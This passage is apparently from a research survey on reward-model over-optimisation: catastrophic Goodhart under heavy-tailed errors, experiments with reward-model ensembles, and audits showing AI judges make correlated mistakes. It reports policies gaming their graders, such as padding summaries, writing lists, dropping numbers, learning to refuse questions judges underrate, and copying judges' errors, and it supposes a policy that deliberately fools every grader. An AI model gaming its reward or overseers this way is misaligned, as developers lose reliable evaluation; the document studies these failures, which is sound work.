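To evaluate TrustRank, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and sampled 50 from each. TrustRank had almost no spam in its top five groups, whereas nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam. The share reached 50% in PageRank's ninth and tenth groups. One of the researchers judged all the sites, which could have biased the results, but the differences are large.

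TrustRank makes errors of its own. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so trust could not reach them, and good sites among them scored the same as bad ones. Spammers can also get links from good sites by posting on message boards or by publishing something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, that contains hidden links to spam. In the paper's seven-page example, a single link from a good page gives a spam page a score of 0.13, slightly above one good page's score of 0.12.

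Combining several scores can fix some errors once trust is part of the calculation. If the surfer always jumps back to the same trusted page, that page and its neighbours score too high. Farach-Colton and colleagues proposed running the calculation from several trusted pages and giving each page the lowest of its scores. If the trusted pages are far apart on the web, each calculation inflates the scores of different pages, and taking the minimum removes the inflation. This resembles an ensemble that uses the lowest of its graders' scores, and it works because the errors differ by design. But the protection against spam comes from the trusted pages. The extra calculations improve accuracy but weaken the guarantee against spam, by a factor of up to about three times the number of trusted pages used.

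How well a score resists manipulation also depends on what counts as success for the attacker. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses a score based on how much trust can flow through the network from one participant to another. The score is asymmetric because it depends on which participant is evaluating the other. No fake identity can score higher than the attacker who created it, which satisfies Cheng and Friedman's definition. But each fake identity may score nearly as high as the attacker, so their combined score can grow without limit as the attacker adds more.

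Outside checks are harder to extend to language models. TrustRank could use 178 approved sites to score millions of others because spammers have trouble getting links from good sites. A reward model also extends human judgements to answers that no person has seen, but it relies on their resemblance to good answers, which a policy can produce without anyone's permission. Checked answers may also go out of date sooner than checked sites. A university's website will probably still be respectable next year, but a policy in training may soon produce kinds of answers that nobody has checked, so developers would need to keep checking new answers from the current policy.

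### Heavy-tailed errors

The search bound assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens to the KL penalty when this assumption fails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any decaying exponential, even e^(−x/1000). Financial returns are an example, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

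The failure works as follows. Take a high threshold t, and change the policy so that answers with an error above t appear with probability 1/t. Otherwise leave it as it was. These rare answers add about 1 to the average score, because each has an error of at least t and they appear once in t times. The KL distance depends on how rare such answers were to begin with. The table gives the distance for three kinds of tail:

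| Threshold t | New probability | Heavy tail, P(error > t) = 1/t³ | Exponential tail, e^(−t) | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold shrinks the KL distance needed for the same gain in score towards zero. The policy could aim for a gain of 1,000 instead of 1 and still keep the KL distance close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, its average barely moves, because the policy still behaves like the original model nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and proved that it is possible for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, whether or not the errors are related to quality.

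Adding graders doesn't remove the danger. When four graders have independent errors with this heavy tail, a very large average error usually comes from one grader's enormous error. Averaging makes answers with such large average errors about 16 times rarer, but at t = 10,000 it raises the KL distance only from 0.0017 to 0.0020. Using the lowest of the four scores raises it to 0.010, because all four graders must then make a huge error at once. In both cases, the distance still goes to zero as t grows.

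The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. When the KL penalty has a fixed weight, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL distance are more likely to both keep growing, in which case quality may improve too. They worry more about training that holds the KL distance at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making its rare bad answers more extreme and gains little from improving the rest.

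They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 30,000 random strings of text were roughly normally distributed. The other's were roughly normal for 16,000 answers from a chat model but ambiguous for random strings. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a KL distance of 13.35, about the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, and would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. These models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, but the results are still reasonable evidence that heavy tails were not the main problem for reward models of that kind.

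If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the ideal policy's true quality without limit. The normal model in the earlier table behaves the same way. Real reward models seem to have light tails but are still over-optimised, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors are not independent of true quality.

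They give an example in which selection fails even though the tails are light and the grader is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but on answers within one standard deviation of the average it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because answers good enough to deserve that score are much rarer. Stronger selection therefore can't raise expected quality beyond the middling range.

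Limiting the score would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because no answer could score high enough to make up for being rare. But a limit can cause trouble when the real stakes have heavy tails, as with a trading program that stops responding to very large gains and losses. It also does little to reduce errors that depend on quality. If the grader in the last example never gave a score above 3, about 97% of the answers that reached the limit would still be middling.

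## Experiments with several reward models

Only experiments can show how real reward models err on the answers that optimisation finds. Most of these experiments copy a 2022 design in which Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement. Ensembles help in nearly all of them, but several models in an ensemble can still reward the same flaw.

### The gold reward model and its curves

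The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

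Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold score over the original policy was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both have to be fitted separately for each method. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls to zero at d = 5. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL distance at which it occurs.

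The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

Gao and colleagues think the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. In their view, random noise in the proxy wastes some of the selection pressure, so α is lower than the proxy's rising score would suggest. The decline, β, they attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If they are right, an ensemble should help with the noise as long as its members' noise is independent, but it can reduce β only if the members also make different errors on such answers.

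Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

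Their theory explains the slow growth and implies a limit on ensembles. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer. True quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so by the same reasoning as in the search bound, its gain can't be more than

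$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL distance the policy may move. This holds however the developer uses the comparisons, which includes training any number of reward models on them. In this model an ensemble can get closer to the limit but can't raise it. However, the model treats all answers as unrelated, whereas a real reward model uses its pretraining to generalise from one answer to another. Graders with different pretraining may therefore add information that the theory leaves out.

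### Three ways to combine scores

Most of the ensemble experiments use some version of three rules. For J graders that give an answer the scores r₁ to r_J, the combined score is one of

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j,\qquad \min_j r_j,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2$$

The last rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, so an answer loses points when the graders disagree about it. In the invented example below, five graders score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

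| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off-topic, fools one grader | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Padded, fools all five | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because one grader's huge mistake outweighs four sensible scores. Both conservative rules correct this, but all three rules put the padded answer first.

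The conservative rules also lower the score of a good answer when just one reward model scores it low. They make little difference when the reward models' scores vary by about the same amount on every answer. The variance penalty then subtracts the same amount from every answer and leaves the mean's ranking unchanged.

Two papers provide some theory behind the choice of rule. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate of convergence for averaged ensembles, based on how close their score is to the gold score on the original model's answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution, and one of its derivations guards against the worst distribution close to the estimated one. If the scores are normally distributed, this gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

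### Five reward models that differ only in their random seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies from copies of one pretrained model, using the same data and settings. Only the random seed differed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

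Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped at random. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL distance of 8.4. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor.

Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score above that of the average single proxy, by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance led to no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Taking the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

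The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was clearly worse.

Each measure made the other work better, which is good news for anyone who hopes to combine more graders with a penalty, as Google combined more signals with link penalties. The penalty weights also differ more in effect than they may appear to. In the formula for the ideal policy, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 when the weight is 0.01, but by only 1.6 when it is 0.2. A weight of 0.01 thus puts almost no limit on how far the policy could eventually move, and the result depends partly on training having stopped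 after 3,000 steps.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five graders disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy had been exploiting individual graders and that the penalty removed the benefit of doing so. Adding a fourth grader to three noticeably improved results, but in most cases a fifth added very little. The formula for the effective number of graders predicts such diminishing returns when errors are correlated, though small gains from a fifth grader don't by themselves show how correlated the errors were.

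### Twenty-five reward models with different pretraining

Reward models can also differ in the random seed used for pretraining, but varying it takes much more compute. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using a different seed and a different sample of text each time. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. People made the comparisons for the first two tasks.

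The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones matched the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same summary the top score 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

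Reward models with the same pretraining were also worse at detecting one another's errors. For the same size and task, the summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 got an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from other models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. So the models with the same pretraining revealed less than half as much overscoring as the models with different pretraining. All the members of Coste's ensembles had the same pretraining.

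To measure the effect on quality, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used a still larger T5 reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the best of 64 Reddit summaries to a summary from the unoptimised policy. Each ensemble uses the mean of its five models' scores.

| Graders | 220 million parameters each | 770 million each | 3 billion each |
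|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five, different fine-tuning | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, combining reward models with different pretraining cut the share of losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. Combining models with different fine-tuning cut it by less than half as much.

The table also bears on whether a developer should use more graders or a bigger one. Five small graders with different pretraining have 1.1 billion parameters in total, but they did clearly worse than one grader with 770 million. At the next size up, five graders with 3.85 billion parameters in total did about as well as one with 3 billion. The comparison may favor the bigger graders, because the judge was also a large T5 model and may score responses as they do. Still, it gives no sign that diversity is a way to get the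 benefit of a better grader with less compute. Coste and colleagues make a reasonable case for ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning, since copying and fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one.

The choice of combining rule made little difference. With 3-billion-parameter graders and different pretraining, the mean reached 90.0%, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. On this task, the more conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller graders.

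### What the ensembles did not prevent

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed over-optimisation. The next table shows the judge's average score for the assistant task with the smallest graders, again using the mean. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further.

| KL weight | One grader | Five, different fine-tuning | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
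| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The single grader's policy was already getting worse at a weight of 0.05. The policy from the ensemble of graders with different pretraining was still improving at that weight, but had started to decline by 0.025. This is roughly what we would expect from the search bound for correlated graders. With larger graders, the policies from ensembles with different pretraining did not decline at any weight tested.

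Rising scores could still hide bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues read the policies' answers and looked for features that had become far more common than in the human comparisons. They then tracked these during training against 770-million-parameter graders:

- The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human data it was about 8%, both for preferred and for rejected answers.
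- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no numbers can't get a number wrong.

The ensemble whose members had different pretraining developed all of these habits, much as its members did on their own. Three of the five members produced about as many lists as the ensemble, and this analysis used only the mean, so there is some doubt about whether a stricter rule would have reduced the lists.

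The lists are especially troubling because the annotators showed no preference for them. The summaries are easier to explain, because people preferred slightly longer ones and the graders extended that weak preference to lengths that rarely occurred in the data. The researchers point out that ensembles express uncertainty well for borderline cases near the training data but tend to underestimate it far from that data.

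For example, suppose that two graders have learned to add points for length, one of them 0.8 points for every 100 words and the other 1.2. On a 50-word summary they differ by only 0.2 points. Because neither has learned to penalise excessive length, the minimum of their scores rises by 0.8 with every further 100 words, so a policy that optimises it is always rewarded for writing more. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, extra words stop raising the score only at 2,500 words.

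### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that even their most diverse ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking. Their data conflict less than their conclusions. Neither group reported that quality declined in best-of-n sampling with conservative ensembles, and both saw over-optimisation in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or too weak for the reward models used.

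Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes were unrelated to an answer's length or style. A network that memorises such mistakes picks up odd preferences that depend partly on its seed, and averaging or a variance penalty can remove many of them. Human labels also contain patterns, such as the slight preference for longer summaries. Every grader trained on enough of the data will learn these patterns.

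The results also depend on the choice of gold model. If the gold model in Coste's experiment overrates lists, proxies trained on its labels will learn to overrate them too, and a policy that writes more lists will get a higher gold score. This would count as an improvement, because the experiment can detect only errors that the proxies don't share with the gold model.

The studies also differ in training length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy roughly to convergence, and they object that a policy Coste and colleagues measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues also chose the KL weight that gave each method its best final gold score. A developer without a gold model couldn't choose the weight this way.

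The studies also differ on the plain mean, which was the weakest rule with Coste's noisy labels but usually among the best in Eisenstein's experiments. This is probably because Coste's graders varied more. Small models trained on randomly corrupted labels make large individual mistakes, which conservative rules are good at catching. Larger models trained on real comparisons disagree less, so conservative rules mostly discard useful information.

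Eisenstein's experiments are a better guide than Coste's for a developer who trains on human preferences. Coste's experiments show what ensembles can do when most of the error is noise.

### Cheaper ensembles

Running several large reward models at every training step takes a lot of memory and time. To reduce both, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one network with three scoring layers, called heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. The heads share the rest of the network, which turns an answer into a list of numbers, and each head weights those numbers differently. With a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this did about as well as three complete reward models.

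*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of ten heads on one frozen network. The whole ensemble needs 9.34 gigabytes and has only 20,480 parameters to train, whereas ten separate copies of the reward model would take up about 90 gigabytes. But the heads may share too much. Finding the best weights for a head on a frozen network is a convex problem, which usually has a single solution, so ten heads trained to completion on the same comparisons would give nearly the same scores. Any disagreement between them would mostly reflect training that stopped early.

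Low-rank adapters are a compromise that gives each grader its own small set of adjustments throughout a shared network, instead of just its own final layer, or head. According to *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), earlier work found that ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. But all members of an adapter ensemble still start from the same pretrained model.

Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The models must also be fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to one another and their average is usually useless.

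Fu and Xue's own method merges parts of one model. They made eight copies, called experts, of certain layers in a language model. They trained the experts together on human preferences, then merged them using learned weights. One expert was always active and kept 75% of the weight. A four-model ensemble took 4.04 times as long as a single model to score answers, while the merged model added no delay.

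They trained policies against each type of grader and asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the policies' answers. The policy trained against the best version of the merged model won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy trained against the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. Against the minimum, it won 28.3% and lost 11.5%. A version trained with fewer active experts lost to the mean more often than it won. Gold scores with the merged models still peaked and then fell, but they ended well above those with a single model.

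These differences are modest, and the reward models were weak. In one test of helpfulness, the single reward model agreed with the human preference only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. A method that improves on a reward model this weak may not improve on a good one. So there is fairly good evidence that methods using less compute can match ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. None of these experiments shows a way to get the benefit of different pretraining with less compute.

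### Graders from different model families

Few developers will pretrain the same model five times to get more varied graders, but they can combine existing models from different families or companies, as several tests did in 2026.

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They took five existing judges and tried all 31 possible combinations. Each combination scored the same 32 answers to each problem, which a language model with 360 million parameters had written. Testing every combination matters because the result of comparing one judge with one group of five could depend on which judges were in the group.

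Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the chosen answers' scores were overstated. The table compares the rules when all five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 test problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
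| Best single judge, picked on separate data | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 13 |

A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance, so there is no evidence that any rule beats the plain mean. The interval for the best single judge also included a difference of zero, although that judge's scores were significantly more inflated than the ensemble's.

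All the numbers are low because the policy was weak. Only 3% of its answers were correct, and only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer on 12 of these, which is much better than chance. None of the rules got more than 13, so most of the available improvement would have to come from better judges.

In a separate test with several model families, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four graders were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of roughly 0.56. They measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes inflate that correlation, so the true effective number of graders may be somewhat higher.

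Reinforcement learning tests an ensemble more severely than best-of-n does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against four evaluators from different developers: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Mistral's Nemo. Each evaluator estimated the probability that a solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these estimates. This reward rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

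The result is hard to attribute to one unreliable evaluator. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, so an evaluator that gives an answer a probability of 1 can't offset three that give it a probability near 0. But one of the four evaluators was the policy's own model, which wasn't frozen like the others, so its scores may have changed during training. A test with four frozen evaluators would be cleaner. Even so, the result is direct evidence against the hope that models from different companies will have different enough weaknesses. It is also more convincing than a fall in a gold score, because accuracy on these problems doesn't depend on a model's output.

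Graders can share a tendency to underrate answers as well as to overrate them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied policies trained against AI judges that had no reference answer to compare with. When the judges underrated a certain kind of correct answer, the policy learned to refuse questions of that kind, even though it could answer them correctly. Using several judges did not fix this. The minimum rule could even make it worse, because a low score from one judge would be enough to withhold the reward.

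The same work distinguishes two types of exploit. A policy may learn that the judge will accept a wrong answer to a particular question, which affects only that question, but it may also learn that the judge favours a certain form of answer, and then it will use that form on new questions too. Eisenstein's lists and overlong summaries are of the second type, which is more worrying because it generalises.

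### Small graders and stand-ins for human judgement

Most of the reward models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Coste's largest had 1.3 billion parameters and Eisenstein's had 3 billion. *DMoERM* (2024), which compared ensembles with a more specialised reward model, used 1.8-billion-parameter models for the policy and all of its graders. Aouad's 70-billion-parameter model was the gold standard, not a member of an ensemble.

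It isn't clear whether ensembles would help more or less at larger sizes. A larger grader makes fewer random mistakes, which leaves less for averaging to remove. Errors that come from the comparisons themselves, which averaging doesn't remove, may also be a larger share of the total. But in Eisenstein's experiments, the benefit of different pretraining didn't shrink between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, and both Coste and Eisenstein found that ensembles still helped at the largest size they tried.

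The gold reward model is itself a trained network. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. They also noted that the design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. If annotators choose answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will give those answers high scores.

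Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They had trained their main judge on the same human comparisons as the graders. When they switched to PaLM 2, a general Google model not trained on those comparisons, they found more over-optimisation. A judge trained on the graders' data can therefore miss some of it. PaLM 2 may have missed some too, since it is also a language model with its own biases.

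Programs that check answers avoid this difficulty, but only for tasks such as mathematics. They can't settle whether an ensemble makes an assistant's advice more useful or just longer.

These policies were also weak. Gao and colleagues didn't think theirs could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for a policy that could. J.C. Penney's search consultants turned to bought links because they knew how Google ranked pages, rather than finding the tactic by trial and error. A policy that understood its graders could likewise look for an answer that fooled all of them at once, and experiments with small models provide little evidence of how many graders it would take to stop it.

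## Audits of how often AI judges make the same mistakes

Researchers can check whether AI judges make different mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. These audits don't require training a policy, so they are much cheaper than training experiments and can include large commercial models as well as small ones.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. People often disagree about this, for example about whether a man playing a guitar on stage is performing for an audience. Each pair of sentences therefore had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most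 common label as correct. Kohli took 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with equal numbers of pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of graders gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 to the effective number. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a similar test with 32 judges on the same three datasets and got an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23.

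Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though they did not always choose the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
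|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier hypothesis) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the nine judges were as accurate on average as the real ones, but one judge's mistake did not make another's more likely. Kohli first measured how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label and each of the three levels of human disagreement. Suppose that on the most disputed items whose correct label is "neither", one judge answers "neither" 60% of the time, "contradicts" 30% and "implies" 10%. For each such item, the simulation drew that judge's label at random with these probabilities, drew the other eight judges' labels independently using their own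 probabilities, and took the majority vote. Kohli repeated this 10,000 times per item.

A better panel might not reach 94%. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. Some of the judges' errors are therefore minority opinions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error correlation was even higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a vote.

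Human labelers' errors were much less correlated than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten people labeling MNLI provide as much information as 5.8 independent labelers, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08. The comparison favors people because the majority human label is treated as correct, so a mistake that most people make is not counted as an error.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' output barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

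### Why better vote-weighting didn't help

Kohli also tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The first gives more weight to judges who were more accurate on other items. The second, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The best result from these two was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, recovering 0.8 of the missing 7.6 percentage points, or 11% of the gap. On MNLI, neither method recovered even 1% of the gap. The third method uses the correlations between judges' errors to set the weights. It recovered 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

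At least one judge had the correct label on 94.9% of the MNLI items. But all three methods keep each judge's influence fixed, even though the judge who is right when most are wrong changes from one item to the next. Dawid-Skene also assumes that judges err independently, so when most of them make the same mistake, it treats their agreement as evidence that they are right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for models answering questions. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

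### Different companies, similar mistakes

In Kohli's audit, pairs of judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from a Stanford one. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% on the Stanford questions, where it would give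 33%. These baselines are probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people. In another test, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and their errors relative to human ratings were also highly correlated.

Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on the Stanford questions. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

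Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each give the right option a 70% probability on average, on questions with four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 52% of the time. If they instead agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

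Errors in the answer key could produce some of this similarity, because good models would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models that estimated quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on the more robust measures. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mislabelling wasn't the main cause in that study.

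Judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones, and every judge showed this bias even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. This can happen because, as Kim and colleagues explain, a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. A policy can therefore earn reward by making the same mistakes as its judges.

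### When every model is wrong

The effective number of graders depends only on correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often a whole panel fails. In this invented example, three judges answer four questions:

| Question | Judges who are wrong in panel 1 | Judges who are wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

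In both panels, each judge is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But in panel 1 at least one judge is right on every question, while in panel 2 all three are wrong on the first question.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate, but this ratio is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). In random subsets of the models, the ratio rose with the number of models, so estimates based on pairwise correlations understate complete failures most for large panels.

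The format of the questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models Chen could compare was correct. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on 10. With four options and dozens of models, one model may pick the right answer by luck. Five AI judges graded the open answers, so errors shared by the judges may account for some of the failures.

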